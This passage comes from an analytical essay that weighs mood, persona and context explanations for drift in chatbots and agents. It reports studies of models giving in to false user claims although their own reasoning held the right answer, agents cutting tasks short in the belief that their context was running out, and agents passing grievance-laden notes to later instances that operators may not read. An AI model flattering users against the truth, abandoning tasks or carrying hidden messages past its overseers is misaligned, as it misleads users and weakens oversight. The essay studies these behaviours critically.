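Here $b$ measures how strongly the model favors the character before it sees any examples, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones.

For example, if $b=-5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the probability starts below 1% and reaches 5% after 4 exchanges, 27% after 16, 50% after 25 and 95% after 64. A chatbot could therefore seem stable for a long time and then change over relatively few turns, and a user might well take this for a sudden change of mood.

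Bigelow and colleagues also steered the models toward or away from each character, which in effect changes $b$. In the example, raising $b$ by 1 moves the halfway point from 25 exchanges to 16. Across their tests, the predicted and observed halfway points correlated at 0.97. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the pattern was in answers attributed to the assistant itself. The experiment therefore shows more about how a chatbot could get locked into a manner it has already begun than about how a user gets it started.

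### Where this differs from a mood

People's moods also depend on how others treat them, so a hostile reply to a hostile user supports the mood explanation and the context explanation equally. If the model is continuing its context, its behavior should change with the content of the text, even when that content involves no feelings, and should change little over a neutral conversation of the same length. The change should also be the same whether the model took part in the conversation or received a transcript of someone else's. If the model has a mood, the change should outlast its cause and affect replies on unrelated topics.

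Political opinions provide a test that involves little emotion. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control. The models then read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing and answered again. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions, the most of the six, and GPT-OSS-120B changed 6.7%.

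The models' answers moved toward the politics of what they had read. GPT-5's answers became 7.2 points more conservative after conservative texts and 1.4 points more progressive after progressive ones. Geng and colleagues think the first shift was larger because the models started out mostly progressive and had less room to move in that direction. They had no neutral text of the same length as a control, so some of the changed answers may be noise, but noise wouldn't consistently follow the politics of the book. We can predict the shift from the book's content, and saying that the book put the model in a conservative mood doesn't let us predict anything more.

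Explicit argument can change models more than reading does. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions. In a version with one-sided persuasion, the models' stated opinions changed early and then leveled off, while the actions they chose kept changing.

### Agreement that grows within a session

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of the truth. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models resist it. A language model played a confidently mistaken user, who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 turns and adapted each argument to the chatbot's last reply. The table shows how often the chatbot ended up asserting the user's false claim, for 100 questions that contained a false assumption.

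| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

On 2% to 8% of the questions, the model didn't give the correct answer even at the start. The models did better on 100 questions that assumed a stereotype was true, with 20% to 62% of conversations ending in collapse.

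These totals can only rise as conversations get longer, so they don't show that the models wore down. A more useful measure is the share of remaining conversations that collapsed in each stretch of five turns. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this was 27% in turns 6 to 10 and between 11% and 17% in each later stretch. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 34% to 7%. If the models were wearing down, the share should have risen. The lower rates in later turns don't quite refute wearing down, though, because the questions on which a model gives in easily drop out first.

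Tang and colleagues examined models that reveal their reasoning and found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analyzed, so forgetting doesn't explain those collapses. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained how stoplights detect cars, but on turn 12 it accepted the user's claim that stoplights weigh the cars, even though its reasoning had identified agreement as a lie. The models in Kruthof's study gave in to pressure in a similar way while still able to recite the constraints they were breaking.

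What the user said mattered, as did how long the user persisted. The adaptive user caused substantially more collapses than a prewritten script. Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, weakening the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them.

Simple copying does not easily explain these results. By turn 12, the context contained 11 replies in which DeepSeek had not given in, so if the model were just continuing its own pattern, it should have held firm again. It may have followed the pattern in the user's messages instead, but copying can predict the result only if we specify in advance which speaker's pattern the model will follow.

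Sycophancy is less common when the user applies less pressure or the subject is different. On the medical questions in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), 6.99% of replies were sycophantic in multi-turn conversations and 2.53% in single exchanges. One of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied sycophancy when users apply no pressure. They collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, averaging about 34,000 tokens per student. They put these chats in the context and then asked the model for advice on a personal conflict. All ten conflicts came from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so a reply that found no fault counted as sycophantic. For comparison, they used unrelated conversations of the same length about facts and writing tasks.

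The comparison partly contradicted the prediction that neutral text changes little. With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic advice 30% of the time. The students' own chats raised this by 12 percentage points, but the unrelated conversations raised it by 9. For Llama 4 Scout, the increases were 25 and 15 points, although these figures leave out many contexts that made it produce gibberish. The unrelated conversations may not have been entirely neutral, since they showed an assistant complying with one request after another. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with the students' chats.

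Giving Gemini a profile drawn from the student's chats and an instruction to personalize the answer raised its rate by 45 points, so a long conversation wasn't necessary either.

The results for political explanations fit the prediction more closely. The students rated how well each explanation matched their own views, and including their chats in the context made no significant difference by itself. The match improved only where the model could correctly infer the student's politics from the chats, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is good evidence that content matters more than length here. It doesn't rule out that the chatbot is eager to please, because a chatbot trying to please would also need to know the student's views.

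### Coding sessions compared with filler text

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, compared real sessions with meaningless text of the same length. They collected 57 long sessions, mostly about programming, from people using agents. Their main test used one session of 1,242 turns. At 12 points in it, they copied the context and asked an unrelated question in the copy, so that the questions couldn't affect the original session.

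Their five main questions included "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the answer sounded fully like the usual assistant. The filler text imitated lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin that designers use as a placeholder, and had as many characters and turns as the real session. After the filler, a model might say it had no preferences, whereas after the real session it chose Python.

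The measure of drift is the score after filler minus the score after the session. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of 23 models, but it was close to zero in Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The session did not affect answers to factual questions, such as what 7 times 8 is.

The timing doesn't seem to fit a mood that develops over hours of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after one step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps, but a gap of 0.68 after 25. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Compaction made almost no difference.

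The events of the session didn't seem to matter much either. A shuffled session, or one from an unrelated project, changed the answers about as much as the original. If the model had become fed up with a particular bug, the order of events should have made a difference. Most of the 23 models hadn't done the work themselves; they were reading a transcript Claude had produced, and probably picked up Claude's direct, personal way of talking.

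The size of the effect is uncertain. When five models judged Sonnet 5's answers, their average gaps ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, so even the direction was unclear. Their scores were more consistent about which models drift more than others. Among models tested in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so the problem persists in some new models but not all.

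The filler alone also seems to have lowered the score, by about half a point. In a further comparison, answers after real sessions scored 0.20 below answers after lorem ipsum and 0.68 below answers in a chat with no earlier text. Copying can't easily explain the filler's effect, because lorem ipsum has no personal manner to copy. Together with the unrelated conversations in Jain and colleagues' study, this effect suggests that a long context of almost any kind can somewhat weaken a model's trained manner.

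Time or a kind word is the natural remedy for a person's bad mood. Ding and colleagues instead inserted a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it one example of a terse answer. The average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. The reminder practically dictates the answers to the test questions, which makes the gain less impressive. But a similarly structured exchange about converting units also raised the score, to 2.00. Some of the benefit therefore comes from any fresh, businesslike exchange, as one would expect if the model continues the style of its recent context.

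### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured departures from the assistant's usual character inside the model. They had three open models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and then answer the same questions as the ordinary assistant. For each character they averaged the model's internal activity $h$ while it was answering. The assistant axis is the difference between the average for the assistant and the average over the characters:

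$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{characters}}$$

The further the internal activity during a reply lies along $v$, the more the model is acting as its usual assistant.

They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with other language models playing the users. The models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding and writing conversations, but moved much further from it when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own awareness. Since the maximum length was the same in all four areas, the subject of the conversation explains the difference much better than its length does.

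Some of these conversations resemble Bing's. Llama 3.3 70B's first replies to a user who was growing attached to it were reserved, but it later claimed it had never interacted with anyone like them. Qwen 3 32B told a user, whose family was worried about them, that they were "touching the edges of something real."

The axis can also help test whether the change lasts, as a mood should. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. That would make it more like a brief emotional reaction than a mood. But messages in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so it would be hard to distinguish a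 lingering state from the effect of a user who keeps talking about the same thing.

A conversation that changes subject is more informative. In one example, Qwen left the assistant's usual range when the user told it to play a broker of insider information, and returned after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport about half the time, although it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests. The model therefore partly recovered without a new session, while all the earlier text was still in the context.

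Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis affects behavior by keeping a model's internal activity along it from falling below a typical value, a method they call activation capping. When they replayed the troubling conversations with capping, the models became more measured and encouraged isolated users to seek out other people. When prompts assigned the models a harmful character, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

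This is good evidence that the axis matters in such conversations, but it may not explain every change in manner. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back toward the assistant along the same axis after a coding session. Its internal activity moved as intended, but its answers didn't become more like the assistant's and if anything scored slightly lower. Lu and colleagues' tests relied on simulated users and models much weaker than the best available.

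### Which character is speaking

The idea behind the axis is that a model learns from its training text to play people, fictional characters and machines of all kinds, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to several earlier writers.

Applied to a session, this means that the context is evidence about who is speaking. In the notation of probability,

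$$P(\text{character}\mid c) \propto P(c\mid\text{character})\,P(\text{character})$$

Post-training gives the helpful assistant a high starting probability. But an irritable speaker is more likely than a patient one to produce ten rounds of bickering, so each round shifts some probability toward the irritable speaker. Bigelow and colleagues' formula is a version of this with only two possibilities, where $b$ represents the starting odds and the other term represents the evidence.

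The persona explanation goes beyond simple copying when it predicts traits that don't appear in the text. Bing's declaration of love may be an example. If the reporter only asked about its desires, there was no declaration to copy, but a lonely machine that falls in love is a familiar character from fiction. However, this explains the declaration after the fact, and nobody seems to have predicted it.

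Geng and colleagues have somewhat better evidence. They removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question from the conservative texts, and Grok 4 still changed its position in 83% to 90% of cases, compared with 90% for the full texts. These figures are much higher than the earlier ones because they selected the texts and questions for this test. Grok 4 evidently wasn't just repeating the book's arguments on each question, and it may have inferred what sort of person writes such a book. But the remaining sentences would still have been full of conservative language, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave small and erratic results.

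The two explanations also differ when the same words mean different things. Marks and colleagues describe models that became malicious in unrelated conversations after being trained to write insecure code. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but it suggested a malicious author only when the user hadn't asked for it.

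That evidence comes from training, which changes the weights, but an experimenter could run a similar test within a session. They could take a transcript in which the chatbot insults the user and add an opening request to write lines for the villain in a play. If the persona explanation is right, the chatbot should be less hostile afterwards than it would be following the same insults without the request. If the chatbot is simply copying its earlier text, the request should make little difference.

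If the model is playing an angry character, "angry" may be a good description of that character, and the description can be tested. If it is accurate, an apology should calm the chatbot more than an equally polite message about the weather would.

The persona explanation is hard to test because training text contains almost every kind of person. Someone can name a character who would have done whatever a chatbot does, whether it stays calm when insulted or gives in after twelve rounds of argument. In Tang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Terra held out for all 25 turns on 35% of the questions with a false assumption, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on only 3%. The persona explanation alone gave no reason to expect either number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often difficult to tell whether a behavior supports their model.

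Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying the character before they look at the result. Lu and colleagues measured the axis before running the conversations, and Bigelow and colleagues chose a character and predicted when the model would adopt it. But the formula also worked for a task with no character, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for good and bad financial news. Its success therefore supports the idea that models accumulate evidence from the context, but it doesn't show that the evidence is about who is speaking.

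## Boredom and resentment in agents given tedious work

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by reading screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. During a recorded coding demonstration, the model left its task and started looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park. In *Claude AI Gets Bored During Coding Demonstration*, Landymore joked that a human employee who did this would have "a terminal case of being bored on the job", after warning that it is risky to think of these models as people.

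Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* mentions the episode in one sentence, as one of two "amusing errors", and gives no cause. In the other error, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. Landymore was sure that Claude hadn't meant to do that. But there is no more evidence of a motive for looking at the photos than for stopping the recording, although looking at photos is more like something a bored person would do.

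An episode that nobody repeated can't support boredom or any other explanation. We would need to know how often the model left its tasks, and whether it left dull ones more often than interesting ones. The model also failed often, completing 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use on which people generally complete 70% to 75%. With so many failures, a few will resemble human behavior by chance, and people are more likely to talk about those.

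Repeated runs are more informative. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which agents had no task. Each model had its own characteristic pattern of behavior rather than exploring at random. This suggests a way to test for boredom, since an agent that leaves a dull task because it is bored should tend to do whatever that model does when it has no task. Nobody seems to have checked whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to look up national parks when it has no task.

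A bored agent would also be expected to abandon goals early. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players collect animals to fill nets and can switch between goals. GPT-5 stuck to its goals longer than people did. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, switched more often than the game required. Centaur had also behaved in an unstructured way in the study's main experiment, so it may just be bad at sticking to a plan, not bored.

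### Claude tells users to go to bed

In 2026 many users noticed that Claude kept telling them to get some sleep. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of such reports on Reddit, going back months. Claude told one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another user wrote that Claude often did this at around 8:30 in the morning and suggested continuing "in the morning".

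If a colleague did this, we might suspect they wanted to go home. People have offered several other explanations for Claude's behavior, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | When the reminders should appear |
|---|---|
| A feature to protect users' wellbeing | Late at night or after long use |
| An attempt to save computing power | When demand is high |
| Phrases learned from training text | When the conversation reads like a late-night one, whatever the actual time |
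| A hidden instruction in the system prompt | Only while the instruction is there |
| A nearly full context window | Late in the context, even at noon |
| Boredom | More in dull sessions than in interesting ones of the same length |

Quiroz-Gutierrez considers the first two unlikely because Claude isn't told how much someone has been using it. The morning reminders are also evidence against a feature that follows the clock. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, favors the training text as the explanation, since it contains a lot about people needing sleep at night. Leo Derikiants, who co-founded a small AI research lab, suggested the system prompt and the full context window as possible causes, and said that only further research by Anthropic could settle the question.

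Anthropic did not immediately respond to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but Sam McAllister, who works there, wrote on X that the behavior was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. His description places the cause in the model's trained persona rather than in anything that builds up during a session, but it doesn't explain how the tic arose. In-context learning may account for some of the repetition, since one reminder in the context makes another more likely.

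The users' reports aren't enough to choose between these explanations, because nobody counted the sessions in which Claude didn't mention sleep. Anthropic could count them and compare short sessions with long ones, and dull sessions with interesting ones.

### Choosing the shorter list

There is much better evidence that models avoid tedious work when they have a choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other, and had them carry out whichever they chose. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, writing numbers as Roman numerals and alphabetizing words) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For most tasks, the shorter version had between 5 and 80 items. The design called for 900 choices per model.

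A model might choose the shorter version of any task just to write less. Wang and colleagues therefore compared tedious and creative tasks that required the same amount of output. For each model and task, they fitted a curve for the probability of choosing the shorter version:

$$P(\text{shorter}) = \sigma(a + b\log_2 T)$$

Here $T$ is the average number of tokens it takes to complete the shorter version, including any written reasoning, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. They then averaged each curve over the range of lengths typical for that model. The tedium gap is the difference between the two kinds of task:

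$$\Delta = \bar P_{\text{tedious}} - \bar P_{\text{creative}}$$

For example, if a model chooses the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 55% of the time for creative ones, its gap is 0.25.

The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. Wang and colleagues give a separate gap for each model rather than an average for all 20, and their main result is that the gap was larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83. Among the nine that answered without reasoning, it was 0.58. (The other two decide for themselves when to reason.)

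Nine models are very few for a correlation. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.37 to 0.96 for the reasoning models and from about −0.14 to 0.90 for the others, so the second result is compatible with no relationship. However, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other measures, such as scores on a science exam and the model's release date, and every correlation was positive, ranging from 0.50 to 0.90 for the reasoning models and from 0.32 to 0.78 for the others.

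In models that don't reason first, the gap grew with capability because the more capable ones chose shorter tedious tasks. The more capable reasoning models also chose longer creative tasks, which saving tokens alone can't explain.

### Tedium or the risk of mistakes

Wang and colleagues argue that developers didn't train this preference on purpose, since many customers want AI for this kind of tedious work. That seems right, but the models may be avoiding likely mistakes rather than tedium. Every tedious task in the experiment had correct answers, while the creative tasks, such as writing a metaphor for regret, had none. The prompt also told the models not to show their working, which makes a task like sorting 160 words easy to get wrong.

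Suppose a model gets each item right 99.5% of the time. It completes a list of 40 without a mistake 82% of the time, and a list of 80 only 67% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning could learn to prefer the shorter list because it is more likely to get every item right and earn a reward. This might also explain why the preference is strong in capable reasoning models, which usually get a lot of such training, although those models also make fewer mistakes and so have less reason to prefer shorter lists.

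Two more tasks could help show whether models are avoiding tedium or mistakes. Copying out a list of words is very tedious, but a good model almost never gets it wrong. Varied logic puzzles are more interesting, but mistakes are likely. A model that avoids tedium should choose the shorter version of the copying task, while one that avoids mistakes should choose fewer puzzles.

Calling these choices preferences also needs some care, because models sometimes choose for reasons unrelated to the task. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a choice between two jobs from different industries, the odds that it would pick the first one listed were 257 to 1, other things being equal. They randomized the order of the options, so this bias can't have produced the tedium gap, but it shows that a model can choose very consistently without anything we would normally call a preference.

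### Disliking a task and getting bored with it

Boredom should normally grow during a dull task and ease when the task changes. The models chose before doing a single item, so even if they do avoid tedium, their choice doesn't show that they get bored. Someone who dislikes sorting receipts may pick the smaller pile every time without getting more bored as the work goes on.

An experimenter could test this by giving a model a long list of words to sort and offering it a different task after every 20 words. If the model gets bored, it should become more likely to switch as the work goes on, and that likelihood should fall after a spell of something else. If it has a stable dislike of sorting, it should be about equally likely to switch at each offer. In-context learning should make it less likely to switch as the work goes on, because after 200 sorted words the most natural continuation is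 another sorted word. Wang and colleagues made the offer only once, at the start, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

Sinha and colleagues and Serval both gave models long, very dull tasks. Some models could still add or count almost perfectly late in the task if the context contained no earlier mistakes. This doesn't rule out boredom, because neither experiment let the model quit, and a bored person who can't leave may also keep working accurately.

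Boredom also involves wanting to do something else. Wang and colleagues looked for this by telling the models to write about anything they wanted. An AI judge described 84% of the 400 essays as contemplative. Memory was the most common theme, followed by attention. The researchers then had a model invent questions that would elicit such essays, and mixed them with real questions from the question-and-answer site Quora. Nearly every model liked the invented questions best, ahead of requests for explanations, troubleshooting or advice.

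This result is striking, but it partly follows from how the researchers made the questions, which they derived from text the models already tended to write. The models may therefore be choosing whatever leads to their most probable output. A person's favorite subjects could be described in much the same way, but a person who can't pursue them for an afternoon gets restless. Nobody has shown similar restlessness in a model that had to sort words instead.

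The models differed more when they had tools and free time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models often got confused by the tools and quit early. An observer who saw only that an agent had quit early might well think it had lost interest, when it had failed to work out how to use the terminal.

A bored worker should also try harder when given a good enough reason. Wang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to improve models' performance by using the models' preferences as incentives and found no reliable effect. So a model's choices don't seem to predict what would motivate it.

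The aversion could still affect the work when an agent decides for itself how much to do. If a user asks it to check "a good sample" of 160 invoices, it may choose a smaller sample than it would for more interesting material. Saying how many to check is a simple precaution whether the agent is avoiding tedium or mistakes.

### Rejected without an explanation

People who do tedious work under a bad manager may become resentful as well as bored. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether working conditions change the political opinions agents express. The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarize a technical document under strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four factors independently.

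| What varied | Conditions | Effect on stated opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or 5 to 6 rounds of revision with no explanation of what was wrong | Less faith in the system after the rejections |
| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip, or a bias toward a human-operated system | No big difference |
| Manager | Respectful or curt | No big difference |
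| Stakes | Nothing said, or a warning that poor workers might be "shut down and replaced" | No separate result given |

Afterwards the agents rated their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. After repeated rejection, they were more critical of the system's legitimacy. The largest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring.

The shift was small, about 2% to 5% of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. Imas and colleagues also report it as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the answers. The largest value was −0.6, for Sonnet 4.5, conventionally a medium to large effect. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Sonnet session with rejections would show less faith in the system than a randomly chosen easy one about 66% of the time.

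The two descriptions are compatible because a model's answers to the same survey don't vary much. If Sonnet's average moved by 0.3 points, a d of −0.6 implies a spread of only about half a point. People's political opinions vary much more than that, so the same shift among people would be a small effect.

Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and labor unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly. The other two models didn't change on these questions. Sonnet started out as the least progressive of the three, so it may have had more room to shift. Geng and colleagues suggested the same explanation for GPT-5.

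### Why resentment doesn't fit well

Resentment is anger at unfair treatment, so a resentful worker should care about losing pay on a coin flip and about a manager who is curt for no reason. Neither made a big difference to the agents' opinions. A lack of data is unlikely to be the reason. Imas and colleagues tested every combination of conditions, so both the comparison of respectful with curt managers and the comparison of easy with repeatedly rejected work used all 3,680 sessions. With about 1,840 sessions in each group, even an effect a quarter the size of Sonnet's should have been easy to detect.

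Rejecting good work without an explanation is arguably also unfair, and perhaps more galling than a curt tone. "Frustrated" may therefore be a better word than "resentful", since frustration is a reaction to being blocked, and only the rejections blocked the agents. The word fits the results, but it was chosen after they were known. Imas and colleagues were somewhat surprised that pay and treatment mattered so little.

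The text in the context could also explain the difference. The rejections took up five or six rounds, while the news about pay came once, after the task. If an agent's opinions depend on how much of its context describes bad working conditions, the rejections should have the larger effect. But the news about pay came closer to the survey, so if recent text mattered most, pay should have had a larger effect than it did.

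It is also unclear which part of the rejections mattered. Compared with agents whose work was accepted quickly, the rejected agents had longer conversations, repeated the same work and received no useful feedback. Researchers could test this by putting a third group through five or six rounds with a clear reason for each revision. If that group's opinions shifted just as much, the repetition or length would be responsible. If they didn't shift, the lack of an explanation would be the more likely cause.

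The experiment provides little evidence about boredom, because the easy and the rejected work involved the same kind of task. Gizmodo's *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose* described bots doing "boring, repetitive tasks for hours on end", but the agents in the harder condition revised one summary five or six times. The word "overwork" in the study's title is also a bit of an exaggeration.

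### Notes that carry the change into a new session

A new session should remove the effect of the rejections, but many agents write notes for later sessions so they don't have to relearn a task. In a smaller follow-up, Imas and colleagues told agents to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves in a different setting. New agents then received these notes and did the easy version of the work.

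The agents that received notes from rejected workers expressed more radical opinions, even though their own work had not been repeatedly rejected. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always discussed the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to appeal.

The note was the new agents' only link to the earlier session, so deleting it should completely remove the change that may look like a grudge. Deleting a note would not remove an employee's resentment.

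The instructions may have encouraged such notes, because the agent was asked for the most important things it had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites an account of the experience. A request for tips on how to summarize documents might have produced notes that didn't mention the manager. Imas and colleagues describe the follow-up as preliminary, and it had only 320 sessions.

Operators may not read the notes that agents write for one another, which is a practical problem if those notes affect new agents' opinions. Operators could restrict the notes to facts about the task, though Imas and colleagues warn that heavy filtering could also remove what makes the notes useful. An experimenter could test this by removing only the sentences about working conditions, then comparing the opinions and work quality of new agents given the edited notes with those of agents given the originals.

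### A character with a bad job

Imas and colleagues suggest that the agents took on the persona of someone who does grinding work, since the training text contains many such people and their political views. They don't claim that the agents are conscious or that their opinions are genuine. A reader who commented on the report similarly argued that the models had recognized the pattern of a frustrated worker under bad management and completed it. This fits the tweets and opinion pieces the agents wrote after the task, in which the words "unionize" and "hierarchy" most distinguished the rejected agents from the others.

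But the results for pay and treatment are a problem for this explanation as well. Underpaid workers and workers with rude managers are also familiar characters, and we would expect them to be critical of the system. If the agents were playing the kind of worker the context described, losing pay on a coin flip should have changed their answers too. Anyone defending the persona explanation would need to say in advance why five rejections turn an agent into a disgruntled worker when an unfair wage doesn't.

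The agents may also have realized that they were in an experiment. Imas and colleagues found clear signs of this in some of the models' writing, and a political survey right after a badly managed job is a fairly strong hint. A model that guessed the study's purpose might have given the answers it thought the researchers expected. But the unfair pay was at least as strong a hint as the rejections, so suspicion alone doesn't explain why only the rejections had a clear effect.

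A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured the agents' opinions and not the quality of their work, so it provides no evidence that a rejected agent does its next task any worse. Imas and colleagues think that agents with less faith in the system might be more likely to shirk or even sabotage tasks, and they plan to study this. They could give rejected and accepted agents the same new document to summarize, then have judges compare the summaries without knowing which group wrote each one.

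Imas and colleagues conclude that companies will probably need to treat agents in the ways that keep human workers satisfied. Their results support only a small part of this advice. Clear feedback and quick acceptance together made a big difference, but equal pay and a respectful manager did not. Telling an agent what is wrong with its work is sensible anyway, because it can't fix a fault nobody has described.

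## Agents that rush when they think their context is running out

Agents sometimes cut a task short as their context window fills up. The best-known case comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. When Cognition rebuilt Devin to run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, its engineers noticed that the model summarized its progress and hurried to finish as it approached the limit. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room left but believed it was near the limit. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) named this behavior "context anxiety."

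The model's behavior also changed in other ways as its context window filled. It ran many commands at once early on, but became more cautious near the limit. It also wrote more notes for itself, sometimes spending more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise.

Cognition first tried forcefully telling the model not to wrap up early. Instructions at the start of the conversation weren't enough, so the engineers added reminders at the end. They then switched to a version of the model with a context window of a million tokens, but capped each session at 200,000. After that, the model behaved normally and stopped taking the shortcuts.

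### How the model knows how full its context is

When Sonnet 4.5 came out, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced that the model could track its available tokens. It does this by reading text in its context. According to Anthropic's documentation, a message at the start of the conversation gives the total, and another after each tool call gives the tokens used and remaining. Anthropic trained the model to use these figures to keep working until the very end without having to guess how much room it had left, but in Devin they seem to have had the opposite effect.

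After 160,000 tokens, the context shows 40,000 remaining if the model has a 200,000-token window, or 840,000 if it has a million-token window. Everything else in the context can be identical, so Cognition's trick may have changed little more than the count of remaining tokens.

The underestimates are puzzling if the correct figure was in the context. Updates come only after tool calls, so the latest figure can be out of date, but that would make the model overestimate the room it has left. The model may have misread the figure or miscalculated. An error that always goes in the same direction fits a miscalculation at least as well as it fits worry.

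### A belief or an anxious state

The term "context anxiety" combines two explanations. The first is that the model acts on a belief about how much context remains. "Belief" here means only an estimate that the model can report and that its behavior depends on. Someone who thinks the library closes in ten minutes will read only the most important pages, and may do so calmly. The second explanation is that a low estimate puts the model in an anxious state, which makes it rush.

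Cognition's trick tests whether the model rushes because it believes it has little room left. If it does, telling it that it has plenty should stop the rushing. If the problem is the length of the context itself, as in Du and colleagues' experiments with filler text, the trick shouldn't help, because the context could still grow to 200,000 tokens. The model stopped rushing, which supports the belief explanation.

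The remedy's success doesn't show that the model was anxious. A larger figure for the remaining context would reassure an anxious model, but it would also change a calm model's plans, so the remedy would work either way.

The evidence is also limited because it comes from a company's engineering report. Cognition didn't publish the number of trials or compare success rates with and without the larger window. It reports that the new Devin was twice as fast and did 12% better on an internal test, but those figures describe the whole rebuilt agent. The million-token setting may also have changed more than the stated number, though the longer-window servers in Anthropic's August 2025 fault made answers worse.

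To separate belief from anxiety, an experimenter has to change one without the other.

| What the experimenter does | Belief about remaining room | Anxious state | Length of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a larger window but uses no more of it | stops rushing | stops rushing | no change |
| Cuts old text but leaves the stated figure low | no change | no change | improves |
| Adds soothing words with no information about the limit | no change | rushes less | no change |
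| Offers an unrelated choice between a safe and a risky option | no change | plays it safer | no change |

The last row relies on the assumption that anxiety leads to avoidance, as it does in people. Nobody seems to have run the last two tests on an agent that rushes. The idea of an anxious state has some support, since researchers have found that internal activity corresponding to "desperate" rises in a Claude model as its tokens run low.

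Anthropic has published a sample prompt for agents that wrap up too early. It corrects the model's belief about its limits by explaining that the software will compact its context automatically, so it can keep working indefinitely. It also includes an order never to stop a task early. If the prompt works, we still won't know whether the model was anxious.

### A larger window that fills up

The million-token window helped Devin while most of it stayed empty. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents fill a window of that size. Three models worked through up to 40 programming tasks in a single session, and their results were compared with results from the same tasks in separate sessions. With a 200,000-token window, the software summarized the older history whenever the window was nearly full. It kept almost everything when the window was a million tokens,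 and the context grew to about 900,000 tokens.

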